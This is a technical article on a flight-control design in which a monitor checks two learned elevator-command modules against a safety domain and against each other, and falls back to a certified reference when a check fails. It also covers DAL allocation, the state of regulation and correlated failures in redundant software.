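# Falling back to a certified reference when two learned flight-control modules disagree or leave their safety domain

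## How the arrangement works

Many times a second, an aircraft's flight-control computer takes in the pilot's or autopilot's command and sensor readings such as airspeed, attitude and rate of rotation. It calculates how far each moving surface on the wings and tail should deflect, then sends the result to the actuators, the hydraulic or electric devices that move the surfaces. A typical result is a 3° command for the elevator, a hinged panel on the tail that pitches the nose up or down.

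Conventional flight-control computers calculate a command from equations that engineers wrote and tested. In this arrangement, two separately built machine-learning modules each compute the command instead. The modules are trained on data, and their parameters stay fixed in flight. A much simpler function, the monitor, checks that each value lies in a range accepted as safe and that the two values agree. If either check fails, the monitor falls back to sending the reference output, a value from a conventionally certified source.

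No public document shows this exact arrangement being flown or certified, but each of its elements is documented.

### Why copy a control function, and why learn one

Civil avionics must meet a catastrophic fault rate on the order of one in a billion (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*). A single computer cannot plausibly reach that rate, so most aircraft carry three or four copies of their critical systems and compare them by voting.

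A learned module could save memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe the collision-avoidance family ACAS X, whose raw decision tables need hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight-management computer has 512 MB of working memory. A small neural network can reproduce most of such a table in a fraction of the space. A learned module could also improve the speed or reach of control itself. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) gives two examples from flight-control software: fast calculation of aircraft dynamics, and inner-loop control, the layer that turns a desired motion into surface deflections and includes elevator commands.

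Some flight tasks have no convenient equation to start from. The French company Thales trained a network to steer a drone that follows a car, because nobody can plan the path in advance when the target moves. The network runs once a second and gives a direction and a radius of curvature. In Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation*, company representative Lefevre said the integrity of an AI system is below 99%, while the required probability of catastrophic failure is one in 10 million or less. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but at face value they differ by at least five orders of magnitude, and better training alone is unlikely to close that gap. Thales used a second onboard computer, built to safety-critical criteria, to close it.

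A control function can fail in two ways, and separating them helps show why a second source is needed. It can deliver no output, which engineers call loss of function, or a wrong output, which they call erroneous function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assesses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. It lists loss of steering and incorrect steering as separate failure conditions and classes both as catastrophic.

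Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* that loss of function is usually easier to notice than a wrong output. A missing signal is conspicuous, but a wrong elevator command arrives on time and in the correct format, just as a right one does.

If a monitor catches a wrong output and simply blocks it, the erroneous function becomes a loss of function. Some systems can tolerate that. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which two networks read airport signs from a camera image, and a monitor marks the output as invalid when they disagree. A crew can taxi for a moment without a machine-read sign, but an elevator always has some position, and an aircraft in flight needs that position to be a sensible one. The arrangement therefore needs a reference output as well as a monitor.

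### One computing cycle

At the start of each cycle, the two modules read either the same sensors or separate ones. Shared inputs make the outputs simple to compare, since any difference must come from the modules. But one faulty sensor can then cause errors in both modules at once. In the runway-alignment design of Paul and colleagues, each network has its own camera, on the nose, the left wing or the right wing. With separate inputs, the outputs of healthy modules will differ a little, because even healthy sensors never read exactly alike.

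Module 1 computes the command u1 from its inputs, and module 2 computes u2. Both commands should express the same quantity in the same unit, such as degrees of elevator deflection, and refer to the same moment. If the aircraft is pitching quickly and u2 is based on an older reading than u1, the two will differ even though neither module has made a mistake. Fenn and colleagues raise a related concern that a learned function may process its inputs faster than a conventional monitor and so lose synchronization with it.

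The monitor then checks whether each value lies in the safety domain, the set of outputs it accepts as safe. This set may change with the flight condition, because a deflection that is harmless at low speed can overload the airframe at high speed. In the simplest case, the domain is an interval from a lower limit L to an upper limit U, and the monitor verifies that L ≤ u1 ≤ U and L ≤ u2 ≤ U.

The monitor then checks whether the two outputs are consistent, meaning that their absolute difference is at most a threshold T (|u1 − u2| ≤ T).

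With r for the reference output, the whole decision rule fits in two lines:

- If u1 and u2 both lie in the safety domain and |u1 − u2| ≤ T, send the learned output.
- Otherwise, send r.

A module that produces no output should count as failing its check. A practical design may also require a check to stay failed for a short persistence time before the monitor acts, so that a single odd sample does not trigger the fallback. The worked cases below omit this delay, so every failed check leads straight to r.

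One advantage of the rule is that the monitor can judge the networks' outputs without any account of how the networks produced them. Hobbs and Li describe the general idea as runtime assurance, in which a white-box monitor, whose inner workings engineers understand completely, watches the output of a black-box controller and intervenes when safety requires it. But Fenn and colleagues observe that it is hard to define safe outputs for a monitor that cannot interpret the inputs behind them.

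The rule also does not specify which value to send to the elevator when both checks pass. Both u1 and u2 are then acceptable, so the monitor can send either one or their mean.

Dmitriev and colleagues send the output of one designated network and use the other only for comparison. This is the simplest option, since the monitor only has to select a value. Sending the mean of the two outputs reduces the worst-case error when one module is exactly right but nobody knows which. The mean's error cannot exceed T/2, whereas the error from always sending u1 can be as large as T if module 2 is the correct one. But u1 would sometimes be exactly right, while the mean never is unless the two outputs coincide.

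Averaging also relies on the shape of the safety domain. The mean of two safe values is always safe if the domain is a single interval, but it can fall in the gap if the domain consists of two separate ranges. For example, an aircraft might avoid an obstacle by turning left or right, but averaging the two turns could send it straight ahead into the obstacle. A sufficiently small threshold would prevent this by treating left and right as a disagreement.

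### Four elevator commands

In an invented example, the elevator's safety domain runs from −4° to +6°, the threshold is 2°, and the reference output is 2.0°.

| Outputs (u1, u2) | Both in the domain? | Difference | Consistent? | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1°, 3.6° | yes | 0.5° | yes | 3.1°, 3.6° or the mean, 3.35° |
| 3.1°, 5.6° | yes | 2.5° | no | 2.0° (reference) |
| 7.0°, 6.4° | no | 0.6° | yes | 2.0° (reference) |
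| 5.5°, 5.7° (right value 1.0°) | yes | 0.2° | yes | 5.5°, 5.7° or the mean, 5.6° |

When the two learned modules output 3.1° and 3.6°, they fly the aircraft and the certified reference stays unused, which is what the designers want on nearly every cycle.

Outputs of 3.1° and 5.6° would each be acceptable alone, but they are 2.5° apart, so they cannot both be accurate and the monitor falls back to the certified reference. If 3.1° was right, the aircraft gets a command that is off by 1.1°, and engineers would call the event a nuisance trip, meaning a fallback when the learned output was safe.

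Comparing the modules' outputs is not enough, because they can agree on values outside the safety domain. Outputs of 7.0° and 6.4° differ by only 0.6°, so a system that only compared them would send one to the actuator. The domain check stops both because they exceed the upper limit of 6°.

In the last pair, both modules command roughly 5.6° when the correct command is 1.0°. The values lie inside the domain and agree almost perfectly, so every check passes and the elevator moves to a position that is wrong by at least 4.5°. The agreement is closer than in the healthy case at the top of the table. A small difference between two outputs is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the modules tend to make different mistakes, because modules that learned the same mistake will produce similar wrong outputs.

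In the worst case, such an error could span the full 10° width of the domain, with both modules commanding +6° when −4° was right. The monitor guarantees that a learned command lies between −4° and +6°, but not that it is right for the situation. For some hazards, staying within that range is what matters, for instance if the limits keep the airframe within its structural strength.

### Why two channels need a third source

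The monitor can detect that two channels disagree, but it cannot determine from their outputs alone which one is wrong. In the earlier example of 3.1° and 5.6°, the fault could be in module 1, module 2, or both, and the difference would be 2.5° in every case.

A third source can help identify which of two disagreeing sources is wrong. A conventional design in European Patent Office records puts one processor in one channel of a flight-control computer and two in the other. If only one of the paired processors disagrees with the lone processor, the computer disables that paired processor. If both disagree with the lone processor, the whole subsystem shuts down.

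Paul and colleagues also use three sources, but all three are learned networks. Each estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading angle, and a flight-management system settles on a correction. Voting of this kind works well against faults that affect one copy at a time, but it is less clear whether it works against the faults of neural networks. Hobbs and Li warn that AI can be brittle and can fail in unusual ways, so redundancy may not be the best remedy. In the case of the 5.5° and 5.7° outputs, a third network with the same blind spot would have agreed with the other two, and the vote would have missed the error.

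When the two learned modules disagree, the monitor discards both outputs and sends the certified reference's value, 2.0°, to the actuator. It could instead use the reference to choose between the learned outputs, in which case it would send 3.1°, the one nearer to 2.0°. Discarding both gives up some performance but simplifies the safety argument, because after a disagreement nothing that reaches the actuator depends on a module that might be at fault.

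The monitor could also compare the learned outputs with the reference on every cycle. In the last case, the reference was only 1.0° from the right answer while the monitor let through an error of more than four degrees, and a 2° threshold would have caught that error. But the same threshold would also reject every learned command more than 2° from the reference, including the ones that improve on it. The tighter the threshold, the less reason there is to have learned modules. How tight to make it depends on how good the reference is and how much worse than the learned modules it performs in ordinary flight.

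### What "deterministic" does and does not mean

The two learned networks are deterministic if their parameters are fixed, just like the reference behind them. The wording of a patent application in the European Patent Office's index, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence and/or Machine Learning (AI/ML) Systems* (2023), can suggest otherwise, because it describes a learned module that contains a "nondeterministic model" and a "deterministic" module that checks it.

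The Air Current, an aviation news service, calls a program deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, and adds that a frozen machine-learning model on suitable hardware may also qualify. Once training is over, a network is a long chain of fixed arithmetic, so the same numbers going in will give the same result. The hardware matters because some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the rounding in the last digits.

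Determinism lets engineers reproduce a fallback exactly by replaying the sensor readings from it, but it doesn't make the output correct. If two frozen networks output 5.5° and 5.7° when the correct value is 1.0°, they will do so every time those inputs recur.

Unlike the learned modules, the reference has a specification that engineers can verify it against. For a conventional control function, engineers first write down the required output for each permitted input, then check the finished program against that document. A neural network usually has no such document. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the training data as the high-level software requirements because the data directly determine the network's behaviour, but the data specify the correct output only for the examples they contain.

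Testing on more examples does not fully fix this. Christensen and colleagues note that no finite test set can certify correctness across a large input space. Mathematical proof goes further but also has limits. They cite Reluplex, a tool that researchers used to prove ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with network size.

A learned function can have a full specification, at least on a grid of discrete inputs, if all the correct answers are already available in another form, though in most interesting uses of learning they are not. Christensen and colleagues worked with simplified collision-avoidance systems that already had a complete table of correct answers, which served as the specification. They compared their network with every entry and stored the correct answers for the entries it got wrong in a smaller table. In their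 best configurations, the network reproduced at least 97% of the data and the smaller table covered the rest.

Even a certified reference can issue a command that poorly suits a situation its designers did not foresee. Verification shows only that it meets their written specification. The learned modules often have no comparable specification to check against.

### Where the combination comes from

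A limited search of patent filings found none that describes the whole arrangement of two learned control modules, a domain check, a consistency test and a certified reference. The nearest is the European Patent Office application on real-time systems, in which a deterministic module decides whether to release a single learned control output. *System for Preventing Corruption of Neural Network in Safety-Critical Systems on Aircraft*, by Romana and Howell, pairs one learned control model with a module that stores test inputs for it. The search could have missed an unpublished or differently worded filing. On the available record, the design is best understood as a combination of documented elements.

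The arrangement takes its two different networks, and the comparison between them, from Dmitriev and colleagues. It takes its monitor, which checks a learned output and switches to a conventionally assured backup, from Fenn and colleagues. Fenn and colleagues also sketch a version with several learned models inside the monitored function, but leave open whether this makes monitoring easier or harder. The practice of enclosing a learned function in trusted limits also exists outside aviation. ECSS (2024), the European body for space standards, gives guidelines for machine-learning models inside what it calls a "safety cage".

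One form of runtime assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, has a substantial flight record. It entered the F-16 fleet in 2014, and Hobbs and Li credit it with saving 13 pilots. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. But it contains no machine learning, and the untrusted controller it guards against is the human pilot. The sign classifier compares two networks, but they label objects in images and control nothing. None of these works checks two learned control outputs for consistency with a certified command as the fallback.

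## Dividing the safety requirements among the parts

Engineers have to work out what a bad elevator command would do to the aircraft before they can decide how to build the monitor or train the modules. That effect determines how often each part may fail and how rigorously its developers must work.

### What a wrong or missing command would do

For large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both set the basic requirement in paragraph 25.1309 of their rules. The manufacturer lists the ways a system can fail and assigns each failure condition to a severity class. Official guidance sets a probability limit for each class, and industry practice assigns each class a development assurance level (DAL), which defines how rigorously developers must work.

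| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, with serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work | 10⁻³ (a reference value) | D |
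| No safety effect | None | None | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident history. Large aeroplanes once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per ten million hours from all systems together. They then assumed, by convention rather than by counting, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions, so each could occur at most once per billion hours.

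A single failure, however improbable, must also never cause a catastrophic failure condition. The FAA's 2024 revision of its paragraph brought the American wording on this point close to the European. For the elevator, this requirement means one computer cannot host the whole arrangement, because a single broken chip could corrupt the modules, the monitor and the switch together. The aircraft needs several copies on separate hardware and a way to compare them.

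Fenn and colleagues point to guidewords from SHARD, a method for analysing software hazards, as a way to find the failure conditions. "Omission" covers a command that never arrives, and "commission" covers one that nobody wanted, such as a command sent after the pilot has switched the function off. "Early" and "late" cover wrong timing, and "value" covers a wrong number. Timing matters because, if the nose is swinging up and down, a correction that arrives half a swing late pushes it further in the wrong direction. Fenn and colleagues add that learned functions may need guidewords beyond these five.

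A wrong elevator command can be catastrophic, since a large deflection at high speed can overload the structure. The effect of a missing command varies more between aircraft, because some have other surfaces that can control pitch. The rest of this analysis uses the strict case, in which both failures are catastrophic, as Paul and colleagues assumed for runway steering.

A fallback should be classed separately from a wrong or missing command, because the elevator still receives a valid command, though probably a somewhat less good one. Engineers might call that minor, but the guidance gives a reference value of one minor event in 1,000 flight hours, so a monitor that trips on every other flight would be a safety problem as well as a nuisance.

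### Turning the classes into targets

Failure rates suit hardware, which breaks at random. For a wrong elevator command, the target takes this form:

rate of dangerous learned outputs × share that the monitor misses < 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the learned pair produced a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, the monitor could miss at most one in 100,000 of them.

For a missing command, the corresponding target is:

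rate of fallbacks × probability that the reference is unavailable < 10⁻⁹ per hour

If the aircraft falls back once in 1,000 hours, the reference could be unavailable for at most one fallback in a million. This limit is hard to meet because the reference is idle on most flights and can fail unnoticed. Suppose its hardware fails once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft tests it only at the start of each five-hour flight. Averaged over the flight, the chance that it has already failed is 2.5 in 100,000, which is 25 times the limit. Designers would need continuous self-checks or more copies of the hardware.

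The rate at which learned modules produce dangerous outputs is the hardest number to obtain. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so nobody can directly measure a rate as low as one per billion hours. Fenn and colleagues find no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components. They mention one earlier project, by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, that claimed to have done it but did not publish the explanation. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), which continued that project, describes the original report as 135 pages long, with a public extract of 104.

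DALs address programming mistakes. Unlike a failure caused by wear or breakage, a programming mistake is present from the first flight and shows up whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Conventional practice does not assign it a failure rate. Instead, developers follow a process that becomes more rigorous as the DAL rises, with more review, more testing and more independence between the people who write the software and those who check it.

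### Sharing a level A requirement

The engineering standards body SAE International publishes ARP4754, the recommended practice for developing civil aircraft and their systems. Under ARP4754, independent parts can share a requirement. If two such parts would endanger the aircraft only if both contained a mistake, the developers need not apply the highest rigour to both.

Revision A of ARP4754, from 2010, gives two options for a catastrophic failure condition:

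- develop one of the parts at DAL A and the others no lower than DAL C;
- develop two of the parts at DAL B and any others no lower than DAL C.

A part that could cause the catastrophe alone gets development assurance level (DAL) A, and that requirement cannot be shared with other parts. The practice, ARP4754, is now at revision B. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) offers recommendations for applying it, not regulatory requirements.

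Functional independence means the parts work from different requirements, so a mistake in one set does not carry over to the other. Development independence means different people, tools or methods produced the parts. The monitor and a learned module can plausibly have both, since checking a command is a different task from computing one. Two learned modules compute the same thing, so at best they have development independence.

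The option with two parts at DAL B is of little use for this arrangement because at least one learned module would have to be developed to DAL B, and there is no agreed way to do that. The remaining option divides the requirements as follows.

| Part | Why it gets this level | DAL |
|---|---|---|
| Each learned module | The monitor can replace its output | C |
| Monitor | Nothing else stops a dangerous learned output | A |
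| Switch | It could send a wrong value by itself | A |
| Reference | After a fallback, it alone commands the elevator | A |

Fenn and colleagues arrive at the same division by examining three patterns that aircraft designers already use.

In the *active-monitor* pattern, a monitor watches a complex function and disconnects its output, or marks it as invalid, when something is wrong. This protects against erroneous function but not loss of function. A typical allocation is DAL A for the monitor and DAL C for the complex function, because the monitor is considered simple enough to verify thoroughly. Fenn and colleagues doubt that the monitor stays simple when the complex function is learned. A range check may not establish that a value is safe in the situation, and each additional check makes the monitor harder to verify.

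The *backup* pattern addresses loss of function. The complex function detects its own failure, suspends itself and signals a backup. In conventional designs, ARP4754A permits a primary function at DAL A with a backup at DAL C. Fenn and colleagues suggest reversing these levels when the primary is learned, so that the conventional backup is at DAL A. But the pattern depends on the primary detecting its own errors, and they know of little evidence that learned functions can do this. Designers must also choose between a backup that performs as well as the primary and one that can only get the aircraft home. The weaker backup becomes harder to justify the more often the primary suspends itself.

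The arrangement follows the *combined* pattern, with the reference as the backup. A separate monitor makes the switch, so the learned function no longer has to detect its own faults. The monitor and the backup must each meet the full safety requirement.

Fenn and colleagues describe several versions of the combined pattern. The monitor can examine the learned function's inputs, but then it needs some information about which inputs the function handles badly. It can examine the outputs, as here. It can also use its own sensors to detect conditions known to degrade the learned function, such as poor visibility for a network trained on clear days. In every version, engineers have to decide when to switch, and they may discover where a learned function performs poorly only while developing it. The boundary that a DAL A monitor enforces would then be based on development work done at DAL C.

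This allocation makes economic sense only if a DAL A monitor is much cheaper to develop than a DAL A version of the function it watches. For the elevator, a fixed interval of permitted deflections is cheap to verify. A domain that varies with speed, altitude, weight and flap setting costs more to verify, and whoever derives it must work to DAL A.

### Three conditions for a DAL C learned function

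Suppose that the wrapper, meaning the monitor, the switch and the reference together, has DAL A. According to Fenn and colleagues, current development practice then demands that:

- the learned function has at least DAL C;
- the wrapper correctly detects every failure condition of the learned function, under all operating conditions;
- no failure of the learned function can make the monitor fail.

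Engineers can protect the monitor by established methods, running it either on its own processor or in a memory partition that the learned modules cannot overwrite. Fenn and colleagues accept that this protection is achievable in principle, though it depends on where designers draw the boundary around the learned function.

If the monitor reads an airspeed value that has been rescaled into the range a network expects, a mistake in the rescaling affects both the monitor and the modules. Either the rescaling software must be developed to DAL A, or the monitor must read the sensor through its own software. The second option duplicates some work but keeps the expensive DAL A software small.

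Fenn and colleagues consider it unclear whether a learned function can meet the other two conditions. They are unsure whether it can reach DAL C partly because, in 2023, the industry had no agreed way to demonstrate what level of assurance a learned function had achieved. A published standard could largely remove that obstacle.

No standard can remove the difficulty with detection, because the condition covers every failure and every operating condition, and some failures of a trained network are unexpected. Engineers can try to detect inputs unlike the training data, but many of the available detectors are also learned, so the monitor has the same assurance problem. Other inputs look ordinary but still produce a wrong output, and it is hard to specify a check for a weakness that hasn't been found.

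Developing the monitor at DAL A gives confidence that it carries out its checks correctly, but does not extend what those checks cover. Even a monitor with no implementation errors would pass the earlier pair of wrong commands, 5.5° and 5.7°.

Fenn and colleagues also insist that designers may take credit for an architecture only once. If the wrapper justifies lowering the learned function from DAL A to DAL C, the designers cannot then argue that each learned module needs only DAL D because there are two of them. Likewise, if an aircraft's separate mechanical control has already justified a lower level for the whole electronic system, the wrapper cannot justify a further reduction within that system.

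### Whether a second learned module eases the detection condition

A second module catches errors that the domain check misses. If module 1 commands 5.5° and module 2 correctly commands 1.0°, the commands fail the consistency test and the monitor falls back to the certified reference. Without module 2, the wrong command would reach the elevator.

How much a second module helps depends on how often both modules make the same mistake. Suppose each makes a dangerous error inside the safety domain in one situation out of 10,000. If the errors were independent, both modules would be wrong together in one situation out of 100 million. If module 2 shared a tenth of module 1's errors, both would be wrong together in one situation out of 100,000, which is a thousand times as often.

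Even if the errors look independent in testing, the consistency test detects module 1's error only when module 2 is right, and the evidence that module 2 is right has DAL C quality. The comparison may run on a DAL A monitor, but it still relies on a DAL C output. Fenn and colleagues specify that monitors should receive trusted inputs, and a learned command is not a trusted input.

The options in ARP4754A make it possible to say when this matters. For a shared error inside the domain, the monitor provides no protection, so the only parts that must both be wrong are the two modules. Whether two DAL C modules are enough then depends on the worst thing that a command inside the domain can do:

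- If it can be catastrophic, the practice calls for one part at DAL A or two at DAL B. Two modules at DAL C are not enough.
- If it can be at most hazardous, one part at DAL B or two independent parts at DAL C would do. The pair qualifies, provided that the developers can demonstrate independence.
- If it can be at most major, a single DAL C module is enough, and the second is not needed for this purpose.

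In theory, the second module is therefore justified in the middle case. Dmitriev and colleagues use the same kind of step in their runway sign classifier, where two dissimilar networks support a DAL C function.

For an elevator, this means designers would have to make the safety domain narrow enough that no command inside it can be catastrophic, and show this using only trusted information, such as certified airspeed readings. The domain check would then satisfy the detection condition for the catastrophic failure, and the consistency test would handle less severe ones. If designers cannot find such a domain, for example because a modest deflection close to the ground can be fatal, adding a second learned module will not justify the DAL C allocation.

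### What regulators would accept in late 2026

As of October 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA has a general rule that would let a manufacturer certify this arrangement for a catastrophic function. Public guidance covers learned components only up to DAL C, and it is not entirely clear whether regulators would accept a DAL A wrapper around them.

ARP6983/ED-324, a standard that SAE is writing jointly with EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, could supply the missing method for DAL C. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on the seventh draft, the standard covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers also may not use it if the safety assessment gives the learned item a level above DAL C.

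The committee's first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. At the time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The committee's EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft covers only supervised learning, so it would apply to a network trained to reproduce known correct elevator commands but not to one that learns to fly by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning). EUROCAE plans to analyze what reinforcement learning would require, with a target date of June 2027.

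EASA sets a similar limit in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in 2024. For now, it will accept only applications whose learned component contains no items at DAL A or B. EASA also says that developers should not reduce the assurance level of items within such a component, and that it will revisit these limits as experience grows.

The ban on reductions can be read in two ways, and the arrangement depends on which one EASA applies. Read literally, the ban applies only inside the learned component. Designers could not split a DAL B requirement between two DAL C networks in the same component, which rules out the middle case above unless each network counts as a separate component. But they could still put a DAL A monitor outside and assign DAL C to what it encloses.

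Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, read the restriction more broadly. They say that a learned element gets no reduction merely for being part of a larger system, and that developers must treat it with the full rigour of its assigned level. If that excludes a reduction based on an external monitor, a learned elevator module would need DAL A, and EASA would not accept it. They work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers and do not speak for EASA, so a manufacturer would need to settle the question with the agency before designing a system that depends on such a reduction.

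The Concept Paper also sets objectives for monitoring, and the arrangement meets only some of them. The domain check contributes to the objective of monitoring whether outputs stay within specified limits. A separate objective is to monitor the range and distribution of the inputs, and the basic arrangement has no check for this. It may also be unclear how to meet an objective, even when the objective itself is clear. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for several of EASA's concepts.

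EASA is extending this guidance and turning it into rules. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems, but EASA's announcement mentions no change to the criticality limit.

The rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal for general standards on trustworthy AI. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, wrote that it was planned for 2026.

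The FAA has taken a more gradual route. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how it handles learned functions case by case, using issue papers that record what evidence it will accept for a particular project. Their main example is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it as a trial because the stakes were low, since it has DAL D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The assurance required of the small network inside it was not reduced because it was only one component of the software. Cofer works for Collins, so this account is first-hand but not independent.

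The case involved altitude advice, not elevator commands, and shows only that the FAA can agree on evidence for a learned function at the low end of the DAL scale. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that there is no agreement on initial guidance for DAL A or B. They also describe an FAA concern that the joint standard concentrates on how developers build a model and does not cover the finished model enough. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. A manufacturer that fully complied with ARP6983 might therefore still need to provide more evidence in the United States.

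The 2021 edition of ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, sets out the components of a runtime-assurance system and how to determine the boundaries it enforces. Fenn and colleagues note in their slides that people increasingly recommend the standard for complex functions that cannot be trusted on their own. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft, and it sets no upper limit on criticality. The safety assessment determines each component's DAL, so where an elevator failure would be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the reference still need DAL A. The standard offers no separate route to approval for the learned modules inside the system.

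## Making the two learned modules fail differently

The consistency test compares the learned modules' outputs with each other, not with the correct command. If outputs u1 and u2 have errors e1 and e2, then u1 − u2 = e1 − e2, so any error they share cancels out and the test cannot detect it. When the correct command was 1.0°, the outputs of 5.5° and 5.7° had errors of 4.5° and 4.7°, but the monitor could measure only the 0.2° difference between them.

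### What correlation costs

Call an output wrong if its error is large enough to be dangerous, and suppose each module is wrong in a fraction p of situations. Let ρ be the correlation between the modules' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the modules are always wrong together. Then:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

This follows from scoring each module 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is P(both wrong) − p², and dividing it by the variance gives their correlation, ρ. Rearranging gives P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

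With p at one in 10,000, the result depends almost entirely on ρ:

| ρ | Both wrong | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 2 times as often |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 100 times |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times |

When p is small, ρ is roughly the share of module 1's errors that module 2 also makes, so the row for 0.1 is the earlier case where module 2 made a tenth of the same errors. A correlation of 0.1 would count as weak in most fields, but if the modules erred independently, the share would be only one in 10,000.

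More accurate modules only partly make up for this. If developers cut each module's error rate tenfold but ρ stays at 0.1, both are wrong in about one in a million situations. That is still 100 times as often as the original modules would both be wrong if their errors were independent.

The monitor can catch a joint error if the two modules' outputs differ enough. If the modules output 5.5° and −3.0° when the correct elevator command is 1.0°, both are wrong, but they are 8.5° apart, so the monitor falls back to the certified reference.

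### Why separate developers make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced the problem of making redundant programs fail differently long before they considered learned control. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and a voter compares the results. Engineers expected this to improve reliability because they assumed that the versions would fail independently.

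*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of a small anti-missile program in Pascal. The program examines radar points, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests.

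Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a heavily tested 28th program. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs if the failures had been independent. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

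The published counts also give ρ for individual pairs. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, which gives a correlation of 0.59. Versions 6 and 22 failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected by chance, a correlation of about 0.001. Both pairs combined one programmer from each university, so the separation between programmers did not predict the correlation between their programs' failures.

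Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180° as well as 0°. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

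The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming attacked it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson had originally claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on this problem, and that a reliability calculation therefore has to allow for shared errors.

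Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how shared errors can arise without any communication between developers. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all possible versions that fail on input x. If two versions are picked at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both wrong) = p² + variance of θ

This has the same form as the earlier formula, with ρ equal to the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p). For versions drawn at random in this way, errors are independent only if every input is equally hard. Inputs nearly always differ in difficulty, so errors should be positively correlated even when the developers work entirely separately.

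Difficulty doesn't have to vary dramatically across inputs for two versions to fail together far more often than independence predicts. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. The average failure probability is about 2 in 10,000. Their figures imply a ρ of about 0.03 and joint failures roughly 145 times as often as independence predicts. For an elevator, the hard inputs might be gusts near the stall, where recorded data is scarce and small differences in airspeed matter a lot. Two learned modules could both be weak there even if they share no code.

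Littlewood and Miller replied with a more hopeful result. Eckhardt and Lee assume that all versions come from the same population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller let the versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both wrong) = pA × pB + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so modules built by different methods can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose half of all situations occur at low speed and half at high speed. Method A produces modules that err in 2 out of 10,000 low-speed situations and never at high speed, while method B does the reverse. Each module is wrong in 1 out of 10,000 situations overall, but two modules, one from each method, are never wrong together. Littlewood's *The impact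 of diversity upon common mode failures* extends the idea to hardware whose failure probability varies with the operating environment.

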